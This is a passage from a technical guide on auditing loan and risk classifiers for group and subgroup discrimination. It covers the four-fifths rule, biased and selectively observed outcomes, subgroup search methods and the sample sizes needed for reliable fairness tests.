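The agencies described the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. Under the regulation, reprinted in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), smaller differences may count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers. Under these exceptions, the agencies would have treated the arrest-record policy as having an adverse impact despite its ratio of 0.94. The guidelines also did not require comparing combinations of sex and race, because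 the agencies optimistically assumed that a neutral procedure with no impact by sex or by race would be unlikely to harm a subgroup.

Fairness toolkits use the four-fifths threshold but leave out most of the legal test around it. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) traced how computer scientists turned the rule into a "disparate impact" metric and built it into popular toolkits. The metric compares each group with the majority, whereas the rule uses the group with the highest rate. In the three-group example, orange applicants pass the metric because their rate is 84% of the green rate, even though it is only 60% of the purple rate. Watkins and colleagues also point out that a legal disparate impact case involves a long argument about comparison populations, statistical tests, business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives, and that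 courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule.

The legal basis is now in doubt as well. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule rescinding its own version in November 2026, effective January 2027. The opinion does not repeal the statute, and some laws on hiring software still require audits that report ratios.

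The rule covers employment, so none of this ever applied directly to the bank. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the US consumer finance regulator removed the "effects test", its equivalent of disparate impact, from its main credit discrimination rule, effective 21 July 2026. A tester who applies the employment threshold of 0.8 to loans should justify it by the harm that a gap of that size would do to applicants.

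### Recorded outcomes that are themselves biased

Every rate except the approval rate depends on a record of who repaid. Suppose 500 of 1,000 past male borrowers and 500 of 1,000 past female borrowers repaid. Clerks overlooked men's late payments but recorded 100 of the women who repaid late as defaulters. A classifier that reproduces the records exactly would approve all 500 men who repaid, but only 400 of the 500 women who did.

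The classifier approves everyone recorded as having repaid, in both groups, so it passes equal opportunity with a gap of zero. But it approves 100% of the men who actually repaid and only 80% of the women who did. The overall approval rates also differ, at 50% for men and 40% for women, but the bank could justify the difference by pointing to the women's default records.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues describe a real case of this kind in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). American health systems chose patients for extra care using a program that predicted their future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they would be. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test against recorded costs would have revealed little wrong. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients,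 so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The best defence against biased outcome records is to use an outcome that leaves less room for discretion. For instance, the bank's payment ledger is better evidence of default than a clerk's decision to declare one. This is harder in criminal justice, since records of reoffending usually show arrests, which depend on where the police look. The tester can also re-examine a random sample of recorded defaults from each group.

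If neither is possible, the tester can calculate how much mislabelling would overturn the result. In the example, if k of the women whom the bank recorded as defaulters actually repaid, the true approval rate among women who repaid is 400/(400 + k). This rate falls more than five points below the men's once k reaches 22. The bank therefore passes only if clerks mislabelled fewer than 22 of the 600 women recorded as defaulters, which someone can check.

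### Outcomes known only for accepted applicants

Even accurate loan records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. In the first example of this section, the bank would see that 4% of approved men and 22% of approved women defaulted. It might conclude that women are worse risks, although 60% of the applicants in each group would repay. The default rates differ because the classifier is worse at identifying which women would repay, and retraining it on these records could worsen the problem.

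An equal opportunity test is useless if it is run only on accepted applicants. The test compares the share of creditworthy people the bank approved between groups, and in a sample of approved people that share is always 100%. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap measured this way is always zero, whatever the true gap. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresent both accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

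Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions can hide a gap between groups. In the example, 120 of the refused men and 210 of the refused women would have repaid. Suppose the model predicts the men's outcomes correctly but predicts only 100 repayers among the refused women, perhaps because it was trained on women the bank had chosen badly. The approval rate among apparent repayers is then 390/490, or 79.6%, for women and 80% for men. The measured gap falls from 15 points to 0.4, so the classifier passes the test.

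Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion depends on each group's refusal rate and on the model's average error among the people refused. For some measures, such as the gap in overall accuracy, the true gap is guaranteed to be below five points if the measured gap and the distortion are each at most 2.5 points. Equal opportunity needs stricter conditions. The tester cannot observe the error among refused people, but can estimate it by giving more weight to accepted people who resemble them.

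Reweighting the approved applicants can also replace the model. If 100 women in part-time work applied and the bank approved 25, each approved woman represents four applicants. If 20 of the 25 repaid, we estimate that 80 of the 100 would have repaid. This assumes that the 25 were no better risks than the other 75 in ways the records don't show. If a clerk chose them because their interviews were reassuring, the estimate is too high. The method also fails where the bank refuses everyone of a certain kind, because no approved applicant can represent them.

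Without such an assumption, we can learn very little about equal opportunity from the data. The men's rate could be anywhere from 49% (480/980), if all 500 refused men would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. The women's rate could be anywhere from 44% to 100%. The true gap could therefore be anything from 56 points in favour of men to 51 points in favour of women.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by statistical parity. They give a criterion for whether the existing classifier could be on the frontier, meaning that no alternative improves fairness or either group's accuracy without making another of these worse. If the classifier would be off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes were, they construct a single alternative that is more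 accurate for both groups and no less fair for all possible values of those outcomes. A tester could then show, without knowing who would have repaid, that the bank has a better option. The software for this is still in development, and they have not yet published applications to real data.

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. If the bank lent to a random 50 of the 500 refused men and 50 of the 500 refused women, it would expect about 12 of the men and 21 of the women to repay. Multiplying these counts by ten gives the 120 and 210 in the original table, and therefore the 15-point gap, though actual results would vary because the samples are small. The bank would also expect 67 defaults, so it may prefer to run the experiment with small loans.

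## Finding the subgroup that is treated worst

A group test compares groups that the tester names in advance. If the bank treats Hispanic women over 60 badly, a tester who compares applicants by sex, race and age separately may never notice. Several methods search the combinations automatically and report the subgroup with the largest gap. They differ in how they search and, more importantly, in how they define a large gap.

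### How averages hide a subgroup

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme case. Half the applicants are Black and half are white, and half of each race are men. The bank approves every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

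Testing by sex or by race alone shows no gap, yet the classifier approves everyone in two of the four subgroups and no one in the other two. Testing for equal opportunity by sex or by race also misses this if half the people in each subgroup would repay, because the approval rates among those people are the same as in the table. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and found milder versions of it when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

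Gaps rarely cancel this neatly, but a test on a large group can also miss harm to a subgroup because the subgroup is small. Suppose Hispanic women over 60 are 8% of the women who apply, and the bank's classifier lowers their approval rate by 20 percentage points. The rate for all women falls by 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 points, well within a five-point tolerance. The subgroup's approval rate would have to fall by 62.5 points before the rate for all women fell by five.

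Testing combinations of attributes exposes this hidden discrimination, at least when the score is the highest approval rate minus the lowest. Galhotra and colleagues prove that this score cannot shrink as the tester adds attributes. A group's approval rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so splitting the group with the highest rate gives at least one subgroup with a rate as high or higher, and splitting the group with the lowest rate gives at least one with a rate as low or lower. The gap therefore stays the same or grows. In the table above, it grows from zero to 100 points.

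Because of this, Themis skips the test by sex and race if the gap by sex already exceeds the limit. The tester learns that the bank fails the test by sex, but not which women are treated worst, and has to request the finer test separately.

The proof does not apply to scores that compare each subgroup with everyone else. Suppose the bank approves all men and no women, a gap of 100 points. If Black men, white men, Black women and white women each make up a quarter of applicants, white men have an approval rate of 100% and everyone else has one of 33%, a gap of 67 points. The gap is the same for the other three subgroups. The score has improved although the bank's decisions have not changed, so a tester who uses it should search the broad groups as well as the narrow ones.

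Lawyers encountered this problem long before computer scientists did. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), Black women challenged layoffs based on seniority. They had little seniority because the company had hired no Black women before 1964. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women earlier, and it refused to let the plaintiffs combine their race and sex discrimination claims. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw drew on the case in 1989 when she introduced the term intersectionality.

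In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* notes that this disparity was larger than the sum of the separate gaps for gender and skin tone, and that recent audits still mostly ignore combinations of such traits.

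### Building rules and ranking the gaps

With two sexes, five racial groups and ten age bands, there are 197 subgroups to check: 17 that use one attribute, 80 that use two and 100 that use all three. A computer can check them all quickly. But the people the classifier treats badly may span several age bands or two racial groups, and then none of the 197 subgroups would match them exactly.

TestSGD, the tool that Zhang and Wang built, therefore allows wider rules. It works in four steps:

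1. **Build the rules.** For race, a rule is any set of values short of all of them, such as "Asian or Black", so five values give 30 rules. For age, TestSGD cuts the range into ten equal bands, and a rule is any run of neighbouring bands, such as "40 to 69".
2. **Combine and filter them.** A rule set takes at most one rule from each attribute. TestSGD keeps the rule sets that at least 5% of the training records satisfy.
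3. **Sample both sides.** TestSGD picks a training record that satisfies the rule set, changes one ordinary input very slightly and runs the classifier on the result. It does the same with a record that does not satisfy the rule set. It continues until it has at least 1,000 inputs on each side and a margin of error of at most five points.
4. **Rank the gaps.** The score for each rule set is the difference between the two rates, ignoring its sign.

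A rule set can also leave out an attribute, so the example has 3 × 31 × 55 − 1 = 5,114 possible rule sets before the filter. The filter reduces the work and removes rule sets such as "men aged 100 or over", for which Zhang and Wang think a gap would probably reflect a lack of data.

Their worked example uses a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The rule set is white men aged 40 to 59. The classifier predicts a high income for 283 of 1,000 inputs inside this group and for 91 of 1,000 outside it, so the rates are 28.3% and 9.1%. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for the first rate is

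1.96 × √(0.283 × 0.717 / 1,000) = 0.028,

or 2.8 points, and for the second it is 1.8 points. TestSGD adds the two margins, gets 4.6 points and stops sampling, because this is below five. It reports a gap of 19.2 points with 90.25% confidence, which is the chance that two independent 95% intervals both hold. Adding the margins is cautious. The usual formula for a difference, √(2.8² + 1.8²), gives a margin of 3.3 points at 95% confidence.

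The margin is too optimistic in another respect. The 1,000 inputs are near-copies of training records, and there may be few records to copy. One of Zhang and Wang's datasets, on German credit, has 600 records, so a subgroup that just passes the 5% filter contains 30 people. A thousand slightly altered copies of their records show precisely how the classifier treats those 30 people, but much less about how it treats others like them.

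TestSGD is fast when there are few protected attributes. Zhang and Wang trained a neural network on records from COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and tested 1,590 rule sets in about 15 minutes. Data on crime in US communities has ten protected attributes, all percentages, and produced 13,282 rule sets, which took about eight hours to test.

### A gap without a direction

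The largest gap in the COMPAS test was 62.4 percentage points, for men aged 40 or over whose recorded race was Hispanic or "other". The network rated 20.7% of them high risk, compared with 83.1% of everyone else. A high rating hurts a defendant, so the search for discrimination had found a group that the network treated leniently. The white men in the income example also received the favourable prediction.

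This happens because the score ignores the sign of the difference. A tester who reads only "62.4 points, Hispanic or other-race men over 40" could easily conclude that the network discriminates against these men.

The missing sign matters even more when someone tries to repair the classifier. Zhang and Wang generated extra examples from the group, chose those that the network had rated high risk, and retrained it with them. The gap fell from 62.4 points to 4.2, while accuracy barely changed, from 79.0% to 78.5%. But the rates behind the gap were these:

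| | Rated high risk before | Rated high risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or other-race men aged 40 or over | 20.7% | 80.9% |
| Everyone else | 83.1% | 85.1% |

After the repair, the classifier rated nearly four times as many of these men high risk, which closed the gap. Everyone else also fared slightly worse. A bank could likewise improve its fairness score by refusing more people from its best-treated subgroup, without making any more loans.

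*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses a signed measure for this reason, and treats identifying the favoured and disadvantaged groups as essential to an audit. For the bank, the tester can subtract everyone else's approval rate from the subgroup's, then search once for the most negative difference and once for the most positive. The report should give both approval rates for each subgroup, since the difference alone does not show whether a repair helped anyone.

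Themis avoids part of the problem because its group score compares the subgroups with the highest and lowest rates of high-risk ratings, which identifies both. On the same COMPAS network, it found a gap of 67.3 points between Native American women aged 10 to 19 and men of "other" race in their sixties. However, Themis filled in the remaining inputs at random, and the records may contain hardly any real people in either subgroup.

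### Training an auditor

Listing every subgroup becomes impractical when there are many protected attributes, or when the attributes are numbers that the tester does not want to divide into ranges. Kearns and colleagues instead train a second program, the auditor, to find an unfair subgroup.

The first step is to limit the audit to subgroups that a simple rule about protected attributes can describe. Without this limit, every imperfect classifier would fail, because it is unfair to the set of people about whom it made mistakes. The rule can be a combination of attributes, such as "Black and female". It can also be a linear threshold, which adds up the attributes with weights and includes everyone whose total exceeds a cutoff.

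For each subgroup, let α be its share of all applicants and β the distance between its approval rate and the overall approval rate. The subgroup's score is α × β. A classifier is fair to within a limit γ if no permitted subgroup scores above γ.

The auditor relies on a link between this score and prediction. Suppose the bank approves half of all applicants, and a subgroup's approval rate is β lower, at 0.5 − β. To keep the overall rate at one half, everyone else's approval rate must be 0.5 + αβ/(1 − α). Now try to guess the bank's decisions by predicting a refusal for everyone in the subgroup and an approval for everyone else. The share of correct guesses is

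α(0.5 + β) + (1 − α)(0.5 + αβ/(1 − α)) = 0.5 + 2αβ.

If the subgroup is 20% of applicants and its approval rate is 30 percentage points lower, the guesses are right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The guesses become more accurate as the score α × β increases. So finding the most unfair subgroup amounts to finding the rule that best predicts the bank's decisions from protected attributes alone.

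Computer scientists call this kind of task agnostic learning. The goal is to find a good rule of a given type for labelled examples, when there may be no rule of that type that fits them all. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to a weak form of agnostic learning, up to some loss of precision. Someone with a fast auditing method could therefore take labelled examples from any other problem, treat the labels as a bank's decisions, and turn the unfair subgroup the method finds into a predictor.

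Agnostic learning is hard even for simple combinations and linear thresholds, so auditing is hard too. Under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no algorithm can find the unfair subgroup in every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that auditing linear thresholds remains hard even when the attributes follow a normal distribution. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends this to thresholds whose boundary passes through the centre of the data.

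A tester with three attributes and 197 subgroups can check every subgroup, so these results are not a concern there. They matter when there are dozens of attributes, because a quick method may then miss the worst subgroup. Kearns and colleagues are also hopeful, because ordinary learning methods often work well on real data even though they cannot solve the hardest cases, and the equivalence means that these methods can serve as auditors.

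Their own auditor uses linear regression. They applied it to the rate of false positives, but adapted to the bank's approval rates it works as follows:

1. For each applicant, take 1 for an approval or 0 for a refusal, and subtract the overall approval rate.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this number from the protected attributes alone.
3. Put everyone with a negative prediction into one subgroup and everyone with a positive prediction into another.
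4. Calculate α × β for each subgroup and compare it with the limit.

Kearns and colleagues used the auditor while training a classifier to predict high-crime communities from 1,994 US records, with 18 protected attributes, mostly about race. Whenever the auditor found a subgroup above the limit, the training method added a penalty for it. The resulting classifiers ranged from one with about 21% error and no measured unfairness to one with about 12% error and a worst unfairness score of 0.025. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time.

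A finding of "no measured unfairness" depends on the auditor, and a regression can miss unfairness like that of the bank that approves only Black men and white women. Neither race nor sex alone predicts that bank's decisions, so the regression gives both attributes a weight of zero and predicts the same number for everyone. A linear threshold could pick out Black women, whom the bank always rejects, but the regression would not find it. Adding an input for the combination of race and sex would solve the problem, but the tester would have to think of adding it.

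### What weighting by size does

Multiplying the gap by the subgroup's size can give a small subgroup a low score even when its gap is large. If the bank's approval rate for 1% of its applicants is 30 percentage points below the overall rate, the score is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. A gap of 0.6 percentage points for half the applicants gets the same score.

Among 100,000 applicants, each of these gaps means 300 fewer approvals than at the overall rate. The score therefore measures how many people lose approvals, which is useful for comparing total harm. But applicants in the 1% still face an approval rate 30 points lower, however few of them there are. With a limit of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up less than 1% of applicants can never fail the test, even if the bank refuses everyone in it.

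Kearns and colleagues include the weight because nobody can reliably estimate the approval rate of a tiny subgroup. The weight also handles a case that TestSGD's filter misses. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, TestSGD's largest gap was for people aged 10 to 89. The network predicted that 3.3% of them would open a deposit account, compared with 41.5% of people aged 90 or over. The filter sets a minimum size for the subgroup but not for the rest of the population. Under the weighted score, this gap nearly disappears, because a group that includes almost everyone has almost the same rate as the whole population.

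### Searching with an optimizer

A newer measure, from *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025), compares the people the bank approves with the people it refuses. For each subgroup, it subtracts the subgroup's share of the refused people from its share of the approved people. The maximum subgroup discrepancy is the largest of these differences, ignoring the sign.

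Suppose the bank approves 60% of all applicants but only 30% of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the applicants. Out of 10,000 applicants, the subgroup accounts for 30 of the 6,000 approvals (0.5%) and 70 of the 4,000 refusals (1.75%), so its discrepancy is 1.25 percentage points.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that the discrepancy equals the weighted score α × β divided by the product of the overall approval and refusal rates. In the example, this is 0.003 / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.0125. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so both measures rank the same subgroup as worst off. Both also give more weight to larger subgroups. Another subgroup with 20% of applicants and a gap of only four points would have a weighted score of 0.008, so both measures would rank it as worse off than the subgroup with the 30-point gap.

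An advantage of the discrepancy is that the amount of data needed to estimate it grows slowly as attributes are added. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 3^d possible descriptions, since each attribute can be yes, no or left out, but Němeček and colleagues prove that the number of people needed for a given precision grows only in proportion to d. By their formula, a tester who wants 95% confidence that the true discrepancy is at most five points above the measured one needs about 78,000 approved and 78,000 refused applicants for ten attributes. For twenty attributes the tester needs about 142,000 of each, although the number of descriptions rises from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion. The formula covers the worst case, and much smaller samples gave good estimates in their experiments on census data.

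That precision applies to a subgroup's share of the approvals and refusals, not to its approval rate. If the bank in the example refused everyone in the 1% subgroup, the discrepancy would be only 2.5 points. A test with a five-point error could miss this.

To find the worst subgroup, Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimization, which maximizes a quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. For the bank, the search would work like this:

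- One yes-or-no variable for each attribute value records whether the description includes it, for example whether it includes "Hispanic".
- One variable for each applicant records whether the applicant fits the description. An applicant fits only by having every value in it.
- A further condition requires at least ten applicants to fit.
- The solver looks for the description with the largest discrepancy.

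The solver calculates an upper limit on the discrepancy for a whole family of descriptions, such as all those that include "Hispanic", and discards the family if the limit is below the largest discrepancy found so far. It therefore does not need to try every description. If it finishes, it has proved that no permitted description has a larger discrepancy in the data than the one it found, which a regression cannot prove.

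*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* compares this approach with the regression auditor on five Californian census datasets, one with 56 million possible subgroups. When both methods searched for linear thresholds, the optimizer consistently found subgroups with notably larger scores, and could do so within five minutes. The regression auditor might therefore pass a classifier that the optimizer can show to be unfair. The experiment used recorded facts, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, instead of a classifier's decisions, but the search problem is the same.

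Descriptions such as "Hispanic, female, over 60" also have an advantage over linear thresholds, because a bank can act on them. They are much easier to explain to a manager or a court than a finding that the bank discriminates against people for whom a weighted sum of 18 attributes exceeds 0.4. The toolkit *humancompatible.detect* can search for the subgroup with the largest discrepancy, or check one named subgroup against a chosen tolerance. The second option suits a tester who is following up a complaint and already knows which subgroup to examine.

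### How the size threshold can decide the verdict

The minimum group size can also determine whether a classifier passes. Suppose Hispanic women over 60 make up 6% of the bank's applicants, and their approval rate is 20 points below everyone else's. With a 5% size threshold and a five-point tolerance, the bank fails. With a 10% threshold, the search can find these women only as part of a larger group. If the smallest such group makes up 30% of applicants and the bank approves its other members at the same rate as everyone else, the gap shrinks to 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, and the bank passes.

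Zhang and Wang varied the threshold on the COMPAS data and on data about whether law students would pass the bar exam:

| Minimum size | Law school: rule sets | Law school: worst gap | COMPAS: rule sets | COMPAS: worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 16.3 points | 2,063 | 62.4 points |
| 5% | 17 | 15.0 points | 1,590 | 62.4 points |
| 10% | 16 | 1.0 point | 1,180 | 43.9 points |

At the 5% threshold, the worst gap in the law school data was for Asian or Black men. The network predicted that 84.5% of them would pass, compared with 99.5% of everyone else. At the 10% threshold, the worst gap was one point, for Asian or white men. A test that tolerates gaps of up to five points would fail the network at the 5% threshold but pass it at 10%.

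The law school figures are inconsistent, however. Only one rule set drops out when the threshold rises from 5% to 10%, yet Zhang and Wang list three with gaps above ten points at the 5% threshold: 15.0, 11.1 and 10.2. At least two of these should have remained, so the worst gap at 10% should be about 11 points or more. The COMPAS figures do not have this problem. There, the higher threshold widened the subgroup from men aged 40 or over to men aged 20 or over, and the gap fell by 18.5 points but stayed far above a five-point tolerance.

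The right threshold cannot be calculated. A threshold of 5% of applicants excludes every smaller minority, however badly the bank treats it. Zhang and Wang suggest that lawmakers should probably decide what is reasonable.

Testers can instead judge each subgroup by the strength of the evidence rather than its size. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed limits on the gap cause false alarms in small subgroups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adjust for subgroup size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the same idea into a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. If the gap is 20 points and the interval runs from 6 to 34, the excess is 6 points. If the interval runs from −5 to 45, it includes zero,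 so the excess is zero.

This scoring lets a small subgroup count if its gap is large enough, but a score of zero may mean only that the data included too few people. The summary score in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* averages over all subgroups, so a large gap in one subgroup is again diluted. If one subgroup out of 100 has an excess of 30 points and the others have none, the average is 0.3 points. A tester looking for the worst-treated subgroup should therefore read the individual scores.

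Any search that picks the largest of many gaps will sometimes pick one that arose by chance, so the tester has to correct for the number of comparisons. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) builds this correction into the search. Its method scores subgroups by how far their outcomes depart from what an unbiased classifier would produce, then compares the highest score with the highest scores from searches of unbiased data. If those searches often produce a score that high, the finding is probably due to chance.

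Whatever method the tester uses, they should set the size threshold in the test plan, because someone who has seen the results can choose a threshold that excludes a subgroup with a bad result. The test report should give the worst gap in each direction at several thresholds. It should also list the subgroups left out because they were below the planned threshold, with the number of people in each.

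## How many people a subgroup test needs

A search for the worst-treated subgroup always finds one, even if the bank treats everyone alike, because samples differ by chance. Chance can also hide a real gap. How often these mistakes happen depends mainly on the size of each group, so the tester should work out how many people each group needs before running the test.

### False alarms and missed gaps

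Suppose the bank offers a selective loan and, in the long run, approves 20% of men and 20% of women. A tester examines 100 applications from each. The classifier might approve 23 of the men and 17 of the women because of who happened to apply. A gap of five percentage points or more will appear in about four such tests out of ten, so a tester who failed the bank for a gap that size would raise many false alarms.

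The standard error measures this scatter. For two groups of n people with approval rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gap is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

The standard error here is 5.7 points. About 95% of measured gaps fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap. Under the usual significance test, a gap counts as real only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, or 11 points here. When there is no true gap, 5% of tests still give a false alarm, so statisticians call this testing at the 5% level.

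Limiting false alarms makes real gaps easier to miss. Suppose the bank actually approves 20% of men and 15% of women. With 100 people in each group, the measured gap must exceed 10.5 points to count, which happens in only about 15% of tests. This chance of finding a real gap is called the test's power. With power this low, the tester also overestimates any gap that counts, because 10.5 points is more than twice the true gap of 5 points.

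The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a test with a given number of people has a set chance of detecting. That chance is called the test's power and is usually set at 80%. Ferrara calls this gap the resolution limit of fairness.

### The sum for a five-point gap

For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, because 80% of measured gaps will then land above the cutoff too. The cutoff is itself 1.96 standard errors above zero, so the true gap must be 2.80 standard errors. Putting this into the formula and solving for n gives

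n = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap².

For rates of 20% and 15%, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 people in each group. Because the gap is squared, finding a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people:

| People in each group | Minimum detectable gap below a rate of 20% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13 points |
| 300 | 8.3 points |
| 900 | 5.0 points |
| 3,600 | 2.6 points |

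The number of people needed also depends on the rates being compared. Distinguishing a rate of 45% from one of 50% takes about 1,560 people in each group. A test of equal opportunity includes only the people who would repay, so if half the applicants would repay, the tester needs twice as many applicants.

A subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants reaches 900 people only when the bank has 90,000 applicants. The tester needs fewer people if the subgroup is compared with everyone else, because the rate for everyone else is then almost exact. By the same formula, about 400 people in the subgroup are enough, which still requires 40,000 applicants. A bank with 5,000 applicants a year would need eight years to reach that number, and would probably have replaced the classifier by then.

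### Searching many subgroups

Two sexes, five racial groups, eight age bands and eleven nationalities make 880 subgroups. If the bank treats them all alike and the tester checks each at the 5% significance level, about 44 will fail by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Each subgroup is then tested at the 0.0057% level, which raises the cutoff from 1.96 standard errors to 4.03. The required sample becomes (4.03 + 0.84)² × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 2,700 people per group. For 880 subgroups, that is about 2.4 million applicants, even if they were spread evenly.

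The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups the tester flags. It uses each subgroup's p-value, which is the chance of measuring a gap at least as large as the one found if there were no true gap. The tester ranks the 880 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most k × 5%/880, and flags the first k subgroups. This method suits a search whose results someone will investigate further, but Bonferroni is safer for a public accusation against the bank.

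Searching also exaggerates the worst gap. Suppose each of the 880 subgroups has 100 people and a true approval rate of 20%. In about half of such searches, the lowest measured rate will be 8% or less, a gap of at least 12 points where none exists. The tester can avoid this by searching for the worst subgroup in one half of the applicants and measuring that subgroup's rate in the other half. In this example, the second measurement would be about 20%.

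The 90.25% confidence that Zhang and Wang attach to a TestSGD score applies to one rule set at a time. It isn't corrected for testing many, and they tested 1,590 on the COMPAS data. If each score had a 9.75% chance of being wrong by more than its stated margin, about 155 of them would be. The real number is probably much lower, because adding the two margins of error gives a wider margin than 90.25% confidence requires. With the rates in their income example, the chance of such an error is about 0.7%, which would mean about 11 rule sets. But exaggerated gaps still tend to rank near the top when the gaps are sorted by size.

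TestSGD would need nearly five times as many inputs to give 95% confidence in all 1,590 scores at once with the same margins. It can easily generate them, but more near-copies of the same records would add little information. This casts little doubt on the largest COMPAS gap, 62.4 points, but it matters for a gap of six or seven points near the bank's tolerance.

### An audit with 78 small groups

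In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on models that predict 16 medical outcomes, such as diabetes and sepsis. They used synthetic patients so that they would know which disparities were present. They divided the patients by 15 single attributes, including race, income and housing, and by three pairs of attributes.

The 78 groups had a median of 308 patients. Fifty-four had fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. None was large enough to detect a five-point gap reliably.

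The required group size is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The text gives roughly 8,000 patients per group for 80% power, but the power table gives 73% at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000. Interpolating between these gives about 9,500. The same table lists a minimum detectable gap of 1.6 points at 8,000 patients, which cannot be right if the test has only a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap. The conclusion still holds despite these errors, because every group had fewer than 8,000 patients.

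The number of people needed is about ten times the bank's 900, largely because Roy and colleagues used the equalized odds gap. This is the larger of two gaps, one among patients who have the condition and one among those who do not. Only the minority of patients who have the condition count towards the first gap.

Large gaps can still show up in small groups, as some of their results illustrate:

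| Attribute | Average gap | Patients with the condition in the smallest group | Outcomes with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 51.1 points | 12 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27.4 points | 9 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 points | 123 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 points | 30 | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security, but the evidence for it was weaker because the smallest racial group had so few people. For age, the minimum detectable gap was 33 points, so the test would usually have missed a real gap of 11 points.

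The largest average gap, 70.3 points, was between combinations of race and insurance. Roy and colleagues did not test its significance, and the smallest of these groups had about three patients with the condition. With three patients, the detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so chance could account for much of the gap. They recommend printing the minimum detectable gap next to every measured one, which takes almost no extra work.

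### Different methods for large and small groups

The formulas above rely on a normal approximation, which fails in very small groups. If the bank refuses both members of a two-person subgroup, the measured approval rate is 0% and its estimated standard error is also zero, which would imply that two refusals are enough to establish the subgroup's true approval rate with certainty.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, therefore use a different method for small groups. Applied to the bank, the procedure is:

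1. Count the approved and refused applicants inside the subgroup, and do the same outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate the gap and a 95% interval with the normal approximation.
3. Otherwise, make a Bayesian estimate, which combines a starting assumption with the data. The default assumption has the same effect as adding one imaginary applicant to each count. Draw thousands of sets of approval rates that are plausible given these counts, calculate the gap for each set, and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.
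4. Report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

They compared the two intervals on a classifier that predicts high incomes from census data. The gaps below are in percentage points, with each subgroup compared with everyone else:

| Subgroup | People | Normal approximation | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
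| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

For the two girls, the normal approximation gives a far too precise finding of discrimination, while the Bayesian interval is wide because two people provide almost no evidence. The methods nearly agree for the two larger groups.

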